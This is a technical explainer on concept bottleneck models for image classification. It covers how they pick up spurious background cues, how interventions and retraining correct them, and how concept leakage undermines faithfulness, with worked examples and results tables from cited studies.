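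In DN-CBM, the fault could also come from a later step. Rao and colleagues trained the autoencoder on CC3M, a collection of captioned photographs from the web. If canoes in those photographs are nearly always on lakes, the autoencoder may use one dictionary vector for both. Or the vector may correctly detect calm water with trees along the shore, but be named "canoeing" because that is the closest word in the vocabulary.

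Counting words in captions would be a partial test. *Impact of Pretraining Word Co-occurrence on Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models* (2025) does this for LAION-400M, another large set of image-text pairs, and relates the counts to CLIP's accuracy. The measure is pointwise mutual information:

PMI(c₁, c₂) = log [ p(c₁, c₂) / (p(c₁) × p(c₂)) ]

If "lake" appeared in 2,000 of a million captions and "canoeing" in 500, we would expect them to appear together in one caption by chance. If they actually appeared together in 100 captions, the ratio would be 100 and the PMI about 4.6. A high PMI for "canoeing" and "lake" would support Rao and colleagues' explanation but not prove it, because captions leave out much of what their pictures show.

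CLIP's errors can also spread to models that use it only as a teacher, such as the Label-free CBM, whose concept layer is trained to reproduce CLIP's scores. Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026) show in *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* that random errors in those scores can cancel out over many images, but consistent ones, such as always predicting "sky" and "clouds" together, do not.

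Even when every human label is correct, a detector may use a blue background as evidence for "wings" if the two always appear together in the training images (Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez, 2026, *Assessing Reliability of Symbol Detection in Concept Bottleneck Models*). *Probing the Probes* (2025) reports that linear concept detectors, like those in the original Post-hoc CBM, often reach high accuracy while relying heavily on such correlations.

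The majority vote in the bird labels of Koh and colleagues could encourage a detector to rely on the scene. When a crow's wings are out of sight, the detector can match the wing label only by relying on something else in the photograph, possibly the crow's usual habitat.

### Birds on shuffled backgrounds

Koh and colleagues tested in 2020 whether a concept layer protects a model from a misleading background. They built a dataset called TravelingBirds by cutting the birds out of CUB photographs and pasting them onto scenes from the Places dataset. In the training images, each of the 200 species had its own randomly chosen kind of place. For example, black-billed cuckoos always appeared on forest paths. They shuffled the places for the test images, so the cuckoos appeared in coffee shops instead.

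| Model | Class error, ordinary CUB | Class error, shuffled backgrounds | Concept error, ordinary CUB | Concept error, shuffled backgrounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 17.5% | 62.7% | – | – |
| CBM, both stages trained together | 19.9% | 48.2% | 3.1% | 6.9% |
| CBM, second stage trained on the first stage's outputs | 24.3% | 49.6% | 3.4% | 7.2% |
| CBM, stages trained separately | 24.0% | 48.2% | 3.4% | 7.2% |

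The ordinary network had the lowest error on ordinary photographs. When the backgrounds changed, it had the highest error, by 13 to 15 percentage points. Koh and colleagues attribute the difference to species sharing concepts. If 40 species have black wings, the training images show black wings in 40 kinds of place, so no single place is a good clue that a bird has black wings.

The background still determined every concept in the training images, since a forest path meant a black-billed cuckoo and therefore all of that species' attributes. But to use the background, a detector for "black wings" would have to memorise 40 unrelated places, which is harder than learning what black wings look like. An ordinary network only has to learn one place per species, which may be easier than telling similar birds apart.

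Even with this protection, the CBMs misclassified nearly half of the birds. Their concept list contained no scenes, so the final layer had no weight for a forest path or a coffee shop, and the background could affect the prediction only by changing the activations of bird attributes. The error on the 112 attributes was about 7%, compared with about 3% on ordinary CUB, which means about eight wrong attributes per bird instead of about four. Some of this increase may be due to the cutting and pasting, because the figures for ordinary CUB come from natural photographs and separately trained models.

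Koh and colleagues warn that an arbitrary set of concepts need not make a model more robust, and there are good reasons to apply that warning to open vocabularies. If "forest path" and "coffee shop" had been on the concept list, the final layer could have identified every species in the training images by its background. Concepts may also be shared by fewer classes, because GPT-3 lists features for one class at a time. A concept that belongs to a single class appears only with that class's usual background. If CLIP supplies the activations, they may contain correlations from the web before any training on birds begins.

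Enouen and Galhotra trained a Post-hoc CBM on Waterbirds with a concept list that included scenes. It classified only 25.8% of its worst group correctly, while the ordinary network trained by Sagawa and colleagues classified 60% of its own worst group correctly. A concept layer therefore doesn't guarantee robustness, though the gap doesn't measure the layer's effect because the two experiments used different networks and training methods.

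### From one photograph to a pattern

The scores for image B show that open water decided one prediction, but they cannot show that the model links water to waterbirds because of a correlation in its training data, since a correlation holds across many images. The bus station is even weaker evidence, because its "plane" activation might come from the resemblance to an airport but could also come from a curved ceiling, a travel poster or noise.

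Counting how often a concept is active in scenes that lack the object would help to separate these explanations. If "plane" were active in 30% of the bus stations that contain no plane but in only 2% of kitchens without one, something about bus stations would be triggering it. If it were active in 30% of those kitchens too, it would simply be an unreliable concept. The count should include photographs that the model classified correctly. A sample of only the bus stations misclassified as airport terminals will show "plane" active in many of them, because its activation helps cause that error.

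The equivalent for contributions is to compare their averages for the same kind of object on different backgrounds. The numbers below are invented averages for landbirds in the bird model.

| Concept | Average margin contribution, landbirds on land | Average margin contribution, landbirds on water | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Webbed feet | −1.44 | −0.80 | +0.64 |
| Perching claws | −1.12 | −1.12 | 0 |
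| Open water | −1.26 | 1.26 | +2.52 |
| Total | −3.82 | −0.66 | +3.16 |

Moving a landbird from land to water shifts the margin by 3.16 towards "Waterbird". Open water, which the model detects correctly and weights heavily, accounts for 2.52 of the shift, and webbed feet account for the other 0.64. The bird's feet haven't changed, so the second part suggests that the water is raising the activation of a bird concept. A single comparison can therefore reveal both kinds of error, one in the row for the scene and the other in the rows for the object.

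The average landbird on water still has a negative total, so the model would classify it correctly. But the total is only −0.66, and a slightly larger lake or a less visible foot would be enough to make it positive. The total is positive for the bird in Image B, so the model misclassifies it.

Averaging over the whole class would hide the problem. If 95% of landbirds are on land, the average contribution score for open water is 0.95 × (−1.26) + 0.05 × 1.26, or about −1.13. A global explanation based on this average would suggest that open water helps the model to recognise landbirds, which is true for most landbirds but wrong for the few on water. When Rao and colleagues removed the scene concepts from their own Waterbirds model, accuracy rose only for birds on mismatched backgrounds.

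Many datasets have no labels for the background. A person can then split the images by the activation of the context concept, though this fails if that activation is unreliable. *"World Knowledge" in the Weights* (2026) describes an automatic search in vision transformers, a common kind of image network. The search combines how strongly one feature influences another with how often the two are active together in images of a class. It linked "graffiti" to freight cars and "bird feeder" to hummingbirds, as earlier research had. In a linear CBM, the corresponding measurements would be a concept's class weight and how often it activates for that class. A person could use a list of concepts that score high on both to choose which backgrounds to compare, but would still have to decide whether each link is spurious.

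The comparison is harder with natural photographs because the groups may differ in more than the background. Landbirds over water may be further from the camera, or in flight with their claws tucked away, which would change the bird concepts even if the model ignored the water. Waterbirds and TravelingBirds avoid most of this problem, since anyone with the cut-out birds can paste the same bird onto both backgrounds and compare the scores.

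## How can one test and correct a suspected reliance on the scene?

The simplest test is an intervention. To check whether open water made a model classify a landbird as a "Waterbird", a person sets the activation of open water to 0. This lowers the margin between the two classes by exactly the concept's margin contribution. For the landbird on the lake in image B, the margin falls from 1.04 to 1.04 − 2.80 = −1.76, and the prediction becomes "Landbird".

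Anyone could have calculated this result from the chart without running the model. The changed prediction confirms the arithmetic of the final layer and shows that this term was large enough to matter, but it doesn't show what in the photograph caused the activation. If the concept named "open water" actually responded to blue sky, the intervention would give exactly the same result. Setting "a hat" to 0 for the strainer had the same limitation.

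The choice of 0 also matters, because a standardised activation of 0 means an average amount of water, not none. If a picture without water has an activation of −1, setting the activation to −1 tests what the model would predict with no water at all. For image B, the margin would then be −3.16.

### Swapping the background

A background swap tests the first stage of the model as well as the last layer. Someone could cut out the landbird, paste it onto a forest and run the model again. The margin then changes by a sum over all the concepts:

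change in margin = Σⱼ (W_predicted,ⱼ − W_rival,ⱼ) × (new aⱼ − old aⱼ)

Intervening on open water changes only one term of this sum. In the invented averages for landbirds, holding open water constant would leave the 0.64 that came through webbed feet, and the chart would show that amount as evidence about the bird.

Swapping backgrounds requires separating the bird from its surroundings. The makers of Waterbirds had outlines of the birds, but most datasets don't include outlines. *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (2026) uses only 287 images on which people marked the foreground patch by patch to train a detector, which then separates foreground from background in the rest of the training set.

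Pasting a bird from a lake photo into a forest leaves cut edges and mismatched lighting, and either could change the prediction. A simple control is to paste the same bird onto a different lake. If the prediction changes in the forest but not on the second lake, the pasting is probably not the cause. The forest can also affect the prediction, so the swap measures the effect of replacing water with trees rather than the effect of the water alone.

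### Keeping only the bird concepts

Rao and colleagues used interventions to correct a whole model rather than just a single prediction. They trained DN-CBM on Waterbirds-100 and kept only the five largest weights for each class, which left ten concepts. They then sorted these concepts by hand, based on their names.

| Class | Bird concepts | Other concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Landbird | sparrow, parrot, crow | forest, clic |
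| Waterbird | gull, ducks | landing, beach, canoeing |

They then deleted one group of concepts or the other and measured accuracy on the test images, where the background no longer predicts the kind of bird.

| Test images | All ten concepts | Only bird concepts | Only other concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on water | 71.3% | 86.6% | 28.5% |
| Waterbird on land | 57.5% | 71.3% | 28.8% |
| Landbird on land | 98.6% | 96.8% | 95.0% |
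| Waterbird on water | 93.3% | 91.4% | 85.8% |
| Overall | 82.8% | 89.4% | 60.8% |

With only the bird concepts, accuracy rose by about 14 to 15 points on the two mismatched groups and fell by about 2 points on the matched ones, where the scene had been a helpful clue. The overall figure mostly reflects landbirds, which make up about 78% of the test images, judging by the group results. The unweighted average of the four groups rose from 80.2% to 86.5%.

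The last column shows that deleting five arbitrary concepts doesn't help. With only the other concepts, the model did much worse than guessing on the mismatched groups. A perfect background detector would score 0% there and 100% on the matched groups, so these concepts mostly, but not entirely, track the scene. Sorting concepts by name can misclassify them. For example, "landing" might respond to a bird with its wings spread, and it is hard to say what "clic" responds to.

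With only the five bird concepts left, the model still misclassified 13.4% of landbirds on water and 28.7% of waterbirds on land, compared with 3.2% and 8.6% on their usual backgrounds. Deleting the other concepts reduced the gap between matched and mismatched backgrounds from 27.3 to 10.2 points for landbirds and from 35.8 to 20.1 for waterbirds. However, the background should make little difference if the five remaining activations depend only on the bird, so the remaining gap suggests that much of the reliance on the scene persisted.

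The "gull" concept may itself respond to water. Most photographs of gulls probably show the sea or a beach, and Rao and colleagues expect spurious correlations from CLIP to persist in the concepts they discover. A "gull" concept that partly responds to water would be too weak for a gull in a forest and too strong for a sparrow on a lake, which fits the errors in both mismatched groups. "Ducks" could have the same fault, and "sparrow" could respond to branches.

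A poor vocabulary is another possible cause, since "gull" and "ducks" may not respond to an albatross. But the model would then miss the albatross on water too, unless the water compensated for the poor vocabulary. A direct test is to run the model on the background photographs without the pasted birds. If "gull" is more active for empty lakes than for empty forests, the concept partly detects water.

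### When deletion makes the model worse

Bénard and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2026 with a list of 533 concepts that combines scenes and textures with the bird attributes from CUB. Both their models had an NEC of 10. The table shows balanced accuracy, which weights both classes equally, so chance level is 50%.

| | Linear CBM | Hoeffding CBM |
|---|---|---|
| Before the intervention | 67.8% | 70.4% |
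| Background concepts deleted | 50.0% | 61.4% |
| Retrained with only bird concepts | 71.6% | 72.7% |

Deleting the background concepts left the linear model no better than chance and made the Hoeffding CBM heavily biased towards "Landbird". The Hoeffding CBM's accuracy on landbirds on water rose from 58.0% to 97.7%, which alone would have suggested that the problem was solved, but its accuracy on waterbirds on water fell from 89.3% to 36.1%.

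Bénard and colleagues attribute this to poor calibration. Their activations run from 0 to 1, so deleting a concept has the same effect as giving every image the lowest score in the training data. If open water usually added 2 to the margin and the bias was −2 to balance it, deleting the concept would lower the typical margin by 2 and switch many images to "Landbird". Refitting the bias alone would correct this shift. With standardised activations, the average contribution is already 0, so deletion doesn't change the average logit, though it can still leave a model with too little evidence.

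The same paper reports an even larger drop in accuracy on MetaShift, a collection of natural photographs grouped by what appears beside each object. In one of six tests, most beds in the training images had a cat on them, while the beds in the test images had a dog. Deleting the "cat" concept from the linear model's evidence for "bed" cut its accuracy on beds from 78% to 0%. Across the six tests, deletion lowered average accuracy from 85.0% to 78.1% for the linear model and from 84.8% to 83.1% for the Hoeffding CBM.

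The 78% is hard to reconcile with Bénard and colleagues' conclusion that the linear model had relied entirely on the shortcut, because the model had recognised most of the beds when there were dogs on them instead of cats. The "cat" activation must have been helping on photographs without cats. It may respond to pets in general, or to bedding, or the deletion may have shifted the balance between the classes. The experiment proves that the predictions depended on the "cat" activation, but not that they depended on the presence of cats.

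A concept can also affect predictions even when its name is plainly irrelevant to the class. On CIFAR-10, the linear model used "ratline", a rope ladder in a ship's rigging, as evidence for "frog". Setting 13 such irrelevant concepts to zero cut accuracy from 96.4% to 85.1%, so their activations contained useful information about the class that their names don't describe, which is an instance of leakage.

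### Editing two weights at a time

Deletion is a blunt correction if the scene is weak but fair evidence. Oikarinen and colleagues instead choose one misclassified image and one concept c, then shift the concept's weights for two classes:

W_true,c ← W_true,c + Δw

W_predicted,c ← W_predicted,c − Δw

Each change moves the margin by Δw × a_c towards the true class, so the two together move it by twice that. If the wrong class leads by d and the true class should end up ahead by m, the necessary change is

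Δw = (d + m) / (2a_c)

The margin m is typically set between 0.2 and 2. For image B, with m = 0.2, the change is (1.04 + 0.2) / (2 × 2.0) = 0.31. The open-water weights become 0.49 for Waterbird and −0.29 for Landbird, and the model now classifies the landbird on the lake correctly by a margin of 0.2.

The new weights also apply to every other photograph. For example, another photograph might show a waterbird with its feet under the water, with an open-water activation of 1.2 and a mistaken score of 0.8 for perching claws. Before the edit, the margin in favour of "Waterbird" was 1.68 − 1.12 = 0.56. After the edit, it is 0.94 − 1.12 = −0.18, so the correct prediction becomes wrong.

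Oikarinen and colleagues made five such edits to their ImageNet model, changing ten weights out of about 4.5 million, of which 34,550 were nonzero. The edits corrected 38 validation predictions and made 17 correct ones wrong, raising accuracy from 71.98% to 72.02%. The ten classes involved have only 500 validation images, so the net gain of 21 correct predictions is 4.2 percentage points for those classes.

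The reported gain is probably somewhat too high. The five edits were the beneficial ones from what the paper calls a "quick exploration", and the same validation images seem to have been used both to choose the edits and to score them. A fair estimate would need images that weren't used to choose the edits. None of the edits the paper describes targets a scene concept, but one could easily involve the scene. It raised the weight of "a green color" for "grasshopper" and lowered it for "cricket". If that concept also responds to leaves, the edit makes the model more likely to classify a brown cricket on a green plant as a grasshopper.

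### Removal and retraining

Enouen and Galhotra combine deletion with a change to the training data. They tested their method, CBDebug, on a Post-hoc CBM and on PIP-Net, a network whose concepts are small, unnamed image patches. Six computer science graduate students flagged the concepts they considered spurious, using a list of concept names for the Post-hoc CBM and the ten patches that most activated each concept for PIP-Net.

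After deleting the flagged concepts, CBDebug has three steps:

1. Label. It records the activations of the flagged concepts for every training image, so that "beach" and "forest" become rough labels for the background. Nobody has to label the images by hand.
2. Reweight. It makes a copy of these records with the class labels shuffled, which breaks any link between class and background. A classifier then learns to tell shuffled records from real ones. If it gives a real image the probability η of being shuffled, the image gets the weight η / (1 − η).
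3. Augment. It picks mostly images with low weights and mixes in a picture of a flagged concept, for instance by blending 25% of a bamboo picture into a photograph of a waterbird on water. The class label stays the same.

The model then retrains on the weighted images. The Post-hoc CBM changes only its linear layer, and PIP-Net changes throughout.

A waterbird on land is rare in the real data and common after shuffling, so it looks like a shuffled record. In one student's session on Waterbirds, the 56 waterbirds on land received an average weight of 7.1, and the 1,057 on water received 0.6. This raised the share of waterbirds on land from 5% by count to about 39% by weight. Landbirds received average weights of 1.1 on land and 2.9 on water, which lowered their share on land from 95% to about 88%. The background therefore still predicts the class after reweighting, but much less reliably.

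The next table shows accuracy on the worst group, the combination of class and setting where the model is least accurate. In this version of MetaShift, the model classifies photographs as cats or dogs, and the misleading clue is whether the scene is indoors or outdoors.

| | Post-hoc CBM, Waterbirds | Post-hoc CBM, MetaShift | PIP-Net, Waterbirds | PIP-Net, MetaShift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 25.8% | 84.5% | 71.9% | 52.4% |
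| Deletion only | 13.9% | 73.9% | 74.4% | 55.0% |
| Deletion and ordinary retraining | 33.2% | 84.4% | 72.5% | 53.3% |
| Reweighting without augmentation | 55.6% | 87.3% | 74.2% | 56.1% |
| CBDebug | 51.9% | 89.3% | 79.4% | 57.3% |

Deletion alone helped PIP-Net slightly and harmed the Post-hoc CBM. Enouen and Galhotra suspect that the number of concepts explains the difference. PIP-Net uses 100 to 200 concepts and can lose a few, whereas the Post-hoc CBM uses only 10 to 30 and may have relied on the background instead of the bird. DN-CBM still improved with only ten concepts, so a model with few concepts can improve if enough of them describe the object.

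CBDebug had the best result in three of the four columns. In the fourth, it did slightly worse than reweighting alone, but its results had a standard deviation of 16 points across the six sessions, so the difference means little. Even with the best method, the Post-hoc CBM on Waterbirds misclassified over 40% of the worst group on average.

The two students who reviewed each trained model often disagreed about what to flag. On Waterbirds, their average agreement was 97.9% for PIP-Net's patches but only 51.4% for the Post-hoc CBM's names. A name can be harder to judge than a picture because it doesn't show what the concept responds to. A shorter list of concepts might also help. In *ANYBOTTLE*, Stammer, Rao and colleagues (2026) select a few dozen concepts for many tasks, choosing those that best reproduce the output of an existing "teacher" model. They warn that the selected concepts will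 reproduce any shortcut the teacher relies on, though a person can find it more easily among dozens of concepts than among thousands.

Enouen and Galhotra also had GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI language model, flag concepts for the Post-hoc CBM. Given only the concept names, it flagged more concepts than the students did. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 2.5% after deletion alone and 58.3% with CBDebug, so the automatic flags worked about as well as the students' for this purpose.

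The automatic flags allowed tests on two more datasets. In CelebA, a set of face photographs, the task was to tell blonde from dark hair, and gender was the misleading clue. Accuracy on the worst group rose from 8.7% to 51.3%, but average accuracy fell from 76.2% to 68.7%. ISIC contains images of skin lesions, some with rulers or ink marks beside them. The score there rose from 39.3 to 58.0 on a scale where 50 is chance, a large gain that still left the classifier poor.

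### How deleted information returns

After ordinary retraining, a model often relies on a substitute for a deleted concept. When scene concepts such as "sea" and "lake" were deleted from the Waterbirds model, its top concepts after ordinary retraining included "water" for "Waterbird" and "bamboo" for "Landbird". On MetaShift, "bedroom" replaced "bookcase" as evidence for "cat". With CBDebug, the top concepts for "Waterbird" instead included "orange wings" and "duck-like body".

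The sparsity penalty helps explain these substitutions. When several concepts carry nearly the same information, the penalty favours using a few of them and keeping the weights of the rest at or near zero. "Water" may have had no weight in the original model only because "sea" and "lake" already supplied nearly the same information. Someone reviewing the original list doesn't see the substitute, so removal may take several rounds.

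Information can also return through a concept that nobody would want to delete. In ordinary least-squares regression with two standardised inputs, deleting input j changes the weight of input k from w_k to

w_k + ρw_j

where ρ is their correlation. A classifier's weights don't follow this formula exactly, but the effect is similar. In the invented bird model, open water has a margin weight of 1.4 and webbed feet 1.6. With a correlation of 0.5, deleting open water would raise the weight of webbed feet to about 2.3.

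Whether this is harmful depends on what the feet concept detects. If it responds only to feet, a larger weight makes the model rely more on the bird, as intended. If it also responds to water, the lake influences the prediction again through the feet concept. Reweighting addresses both cases because it reduces the benefit of using the background through any concept, but only for scenes that the flagged concepts detect.

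### Automatic corrections and their controls

*Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail* (2026) looks for shortcuts without needing flagged concepts or background labels. It splits the internal activations of a trained image network into concepts and checks how each would change during a small training step that corrects an error. Concepts that encode a shortcut tend to increase when the step corrects a missed example of a class and decrease when it corrects a false alarm. Concepts that describe the class itself show much less of this asymmetry. Suppressing the suspected shortcut concepts substantially improved worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds and CelebA.

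*Intervening in Black Box* also uses its analysis of confused classes to correct an ordinary network. It deletes the most harmful concepts from a CBM that imitates the network, then trains the network to follow the corrected CBM. Accuracy rose by up to 2.64 points. Deleting random concepts instead gave results only 0.16 to 0.97 points worse. For one network on CUB, accuracy went from 74.75% to 75.39% with the chosen concepts and to 75.23% with random ones, so most of that gain didn't depend on finding the right concepts. The final step trains the network on validation images, which might account for some of the gain. The paper has no test with changed backgrounds, so its gains are weak evidence that the correction reduces reliance on the scene.

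One can also correct the training set before training. *Mind the Tail* (2026) selects training images that together cover a broad range of concepts. On Waterbirds, 18.8% of the selected images showed a bird on the "wrong" background, compared with 5% in the full training set and less than 10% for the other selection methods it was compared with.

To test whether this mix alone explained the improvement, the researchers drew random images in the same proportions. Worst-group accuracy was 63.7%, higher than the 52.3% from ordinary random selection but lower than the result from concept-based selection. The choice of images within each group also mattered. With the proportions fixed, picking difficult examples gave 52.2%, and picking easy ones gave 64.0%.

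## Does a named concept measure what its name says?

A contribution score gives the exact amount that a concept output adds to a class logit in the last layer of a concept bottleneck model. It doesn't measure how accurately the earlier layers detect the concept. For example, an output may add 1.35 to the "Waterbird" logit, but "webbed feet" is only the name someone gave that output. Concept faithfulness is the degree to which an output represents the concept it is named after, and it can't be calculated from the last layer alone.

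Many CBMs can classify images accurately without detecting the concepts they name, for a reason that takes one line of algebra to show. High accuracy is therefore not reliable evidence of faithfulness. Even a model that recognises 72% of ImageNet photographs using only its scores for named concepts may not have detected those concepts.

### Two linear layers make one

The Label-free CBM multiplies an image's embedding f by a matrix W_c to get the activations, and multiplies the activations by the class weights W_F to get the logits. Leaving out constants,

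z = W_F (W_c f) = (W_F W_c) f

The product of two matrices is a single matrix, so the whole calculation is a linear classifier on the embedding. Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*, call this the linearity problem. If the concepts together preserve all the information in the embedding, then for any linear classifier on the embedding, there is a set of class weights that reproduces it, whatever the concepts mean.

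Suppose the embedding has only two numbers, f₁ and f₂, and the best classifier for "Waterbird" is 3f₁ + f₂. Here are two models that both compute it, with their contributions for an image where f₁ = 1 and f₂ = 2:

| | "Webbed feet" | "Open water" | Class weights | Contributions | Logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | f₁ | f₂ | 3 and 1 | 3 and 2 | 5 |
| Model 2 | f₁ + f₂ | f₁ − f₂ | 2 and 1 | 6 and −1 | 5 |

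The two models give every possible image the same logit, so their accuracy is the same on any test set. But the water's contribution to "Waterbird" is positive in one model's chart and negative in the other's.

Tapli and colleagues trained linear CBMs on ImageNet-100 with two unsuitable concept lists, one of Roman law terms from Wikipedia and one of random strings such as "hboxpfschan". This is possible because a vision-language model can score photographs even for a meaningless string. Both lists gave almost the same accuracy as sensible concepts. Tapli and colleagues report accuracies above 85% for each, compared with 91.3% for a linear classifier on the embedding itself.

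Tapli and colleagues add a non-linear step to the concept layer, replacing negative values with zero, so that the matrices no longer merge. With this change, using random strings instead of sensible concepts lowers accuracy on ImageNet-100 by about 25 points, from 85.5% to roughly 60%, where guessing would get 1%. Accuracy now depends on the concept list, but meaningless concepts still carry a great deal of information about the class. The researchers say that their final model, CBM-Suite, needs further testing for leakage.

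They also propose checking the concept list before training. For each image, they take the 100 highest concept scores, turn them into probabilities and compute the entropy, which is low when a few concepts stand out and reaches ln 100 ≈ 4.61 when all 100 score the same. On Places365, the entropy was 3.08 for concepts from GPT-3 and 4.51 for Roman law concepts. On CUB, the gap was much smaller, with 4.31 for the human-chosen bird attributes and 4.49 for Roman law concepts. The check can be used to reject an absurd list, but a low value shows only that the vision-language model responds selectively to the words, possibly for the wrong reasons.

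### Random directions as concepts

Schmalwasser and colleagues filled the concept layer with random numbers instead of named concepts, froze it, and trained only the final linear layer. On CUB, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Elements, a synthetic set of coloured and textured shapes, accuracy approached that of the network without a concept layer as they added random concepts. CBMs with meaningful concepts, taken from a labelled dataset, a knowledge graph or GPT-3, were only marginally more accurate than CBMs with the same number of random ones.

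The explanation extends the two-number example. Suppose the embeddings vary in only m independent directions, so that f = Uz, where z is a list of m numbers and U is a fixed matrix. If P is the random concept layer and it has at least m concepts, then the activations a = Pf almost certainly determine the embedding:

f = U (PU)⁺ a

The symbol ⁺ is the pseudoinverse, which here recovers z from a. The final layer can therefore undo the random mixing and then apply whatever classifier would have worked on the embedding. An embedding of 2,000 numbers that varies in only 100 directions would need 100 random concepts. Real embeddings don't lie exactly in such a subspace, so the formula is an idealisation. But Schmalwasser and colleagues trained a linear decoder to rebuild the embeddings from the random activations, and its error fell steadily as the number of concepts grew.

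### How an accurate concept can leak

A model can predict a concept correctly for every image while the concept's activation still carries information that its name doesn't describe. For example, suppose two species of gull, A and B, both have yellow bills. The first stage might give "yellow bill" an activation of 0.95 for every A and 0.85 for every B, perhaps because it has picked up a difference in their wings. With a threshold of 0.5, the concept is still correct for every bird.

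The final layer can now separate the species. If "yellow bill" has a weight of 20 in the margin of A over B, and the biases contribute −18, the margin is 20 × 0.95 − 18 = 1 for an A and 20 × 0.85 − 18 = −1 for a B. A chart for an A would show a very large contribution from bill colour, even though bill colour doesn't distinguish the two species. If a person sees that the bill is yellow and correctly sets the activation to 1, the margin becomes 2 for both species, and the model classifies every B as an A.

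*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) defines this kind of leakage using mutual information, which is how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. Task leakage occurs when a concept's activation has more mutual information with the class than the concept's true label has. If the two gulls are equally common, the true bill colour provides 0 bits about the species and the activation provides 1 bit. Inter-concept leakage occurs when the activation has more mutual information with another concept than the true label has. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti and Harbron, 2025) introduces a score for each type of leakage.

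Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025) argue in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* that ordinary training permits leakage because it rewards an activation for predicting its concept and never penalises it for containing anything else. In the extreme case, a single concept's representation could encode the whole image and still satisfy the training objective.

To measure the leak, they left some known attributes off the concept list and trained two small networks to predict each missing attribute. One network received only the true concept labels, and the other also received the CBM's concept representations. If the second network's predictions were less uncertain, the extra information must have come from the representations. They then built a "minimal" CBM, with a penalty that makes each representation predictable from its concept's label alone.

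| Dataset | Missing information found in ordinary CBM | In minimal CBM | Class accuracy, ordinary CBM | Class accuracy, minimal CBM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPI3D | 28.1% | 0.0% | 99.9% | 24.9% |
| Shapes3D | 18.1% | 0.0% | 100.0% | 30.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 18.5% | 17.6% | 73.8% | 70.5% |
| CUB | 3.8% | 2.4% | 77.6% | 73.5% |
| AwA2 (animals) | 1.4% | 0.7% | 91.1% | 88.7% |

The minimal CBM in the table uses the strongest penalty tested. MPI3D and Shapes3D are artificial image sets that vary in a few known factors. Their concepts provide little information about the class, yet the ordinary CBM predicted every concept correctly and classified almost perfectly. Most of its accuracy must therefore have come from leaked information. A chart of its contributions would have shown the effect of that information as coming entirely from the named concepts.

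The leak was far smaller on CUB and AwA2, where the concepts are nearly sufficient for the task. On CIFAR-10, the penalty hardly reduced it, and Almudévar and colleagues acknowledge that it is difficult to remove completely on varied photographs. They also found that correcting many concepts in an ordinary CBM could increase its error, as it does for the gulls.

### Concepts learned from the wrong pictures

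Leakage is information in an activation beyond its concept. A concept can also fail more simply, by not tracking what its name describes. Schmalwasser and colleagues call a concept layer faithful if no other setting of its parameters would predict the true concept labels better on the task's images. They identify two causes of unfaithfulness in CBMs built on a frozen network.

One cause is a shift between datasets. A Post-hoc CBM may learn "striped" from fabric samples and then look for it on birds. The meaning of the word is the same in both places, but the embeddings of the pictures may differ so much that the boundary between striped and plain fabric falls in the wrong place for birds. A result from learning theory bounds the damage:

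concept error on the task ≤ concept error on the borrowed images + d/2 + small terms

Here d measures how much the network's embeddings of the two sets of images differ. To estimate it, one trains a classifier to tell the two sets apart from their embeddings. If its error rate is ε, then d ≈ 2(1 − 2ε), which is 0 when the classifier does no better than chance and approaches 2 as its error rate approaches 0. The correlation between d and the actual loss of concept accuracy was above 0.9 on Elements and above 0.85 in a test that transferred concepts between CUB and Broden, a general collection of labelled images. This check takes unusually little work because nobody has to label concepts in the task's images.

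### When labelling errors cancel and when they don't

The other cause is a labelling model, such as CLIP, that makes the same mistake again and again. Let c̃(x) be the label that the model assigns to image x for some concept, c*(x) the true label, and f_j(x) the j-th number in the image's embedding. For a linear concept layer, the errors do no harm if

average of (c̃(x) − c*(x)) × f_j(x) = 0, for every j

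Errors are harmless if they are unrelated to anything in the embedding. Schmalwasser and colleagues illustrate a harmful case with a model that marks "boat" wherever it detects water. Suppose 40 of 100 photographs show water, 10 of those 40 also show a boat, and f_j is 1 for water and 0 otherwise. The model makes 30 errors, all on photographs with water, so the average product of the error and f_j is 30/100 = 0.3. The concept layer will learn to detect water but will still be named "boat". If the errors were random instead, as often too high as too low on photographs with water and on those without, the products would cancel out.

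The same mechanism may have produced "canoeing" for a photograph of an empty lake. It also makes agreement with the labelling model a weak test. The "boat" concept matches its training labels on all 100 photographs but is correct on only 70 of them.

Schmalwasser and colleagues used the known labels in the Elements data to check whether concept activations measure what they are named after. Each image in the final task contains one object, such as a red striped square, and belongs to one of 36 classes. They trained several concept layers and put two classifiers on top of each. One was trained in the ordinary way, and the other applied the correct rule from concepts to classes, so it could succeed only if the activations measured the concepts they were named after.

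| Source of the concept labels | Concept accuracy on the task | Trained classifier | Correct rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Post-hoc CBM, true labels, same kind of image | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Post-hoc CBM, true labels, abstract patterns | 0.77 | 1.00 | 0.21 |
| Label-free CBM, true labels with 25% random errors | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| Label-free CBM, CLIP | 0.56 | 0.99 | 0.54 |
| Label-free CBM, DINOv3 | 0.58 | 1.00 | 0.78 |
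| VLG-CBM, Grounding DINO | 0.85 | 1.00 | 0.04 |

The trained classifier was nearly perfect in every row, so its scores do not distinguish the six models. VLG-CBM scored 0.04 with the correct rule on the same activations, barely above the 0.028 expected from guessing. Its trained classifier had learned to use whatever the activations actually responded to. By contrast, random errors in a quarter of the labels did almost no damage.

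VLG-CBM probably reaches a concept accuracy of 0.85 despite this failure because most concepts are absent from any one image, so a detector that rarely responds is usually right. The rule, however, depends on the few concepts that are present. Schmalwasser and colleagues found that Grounding DINO, the object detector that supplies VLG-CBM's labels, had trouble detecting these concepts.

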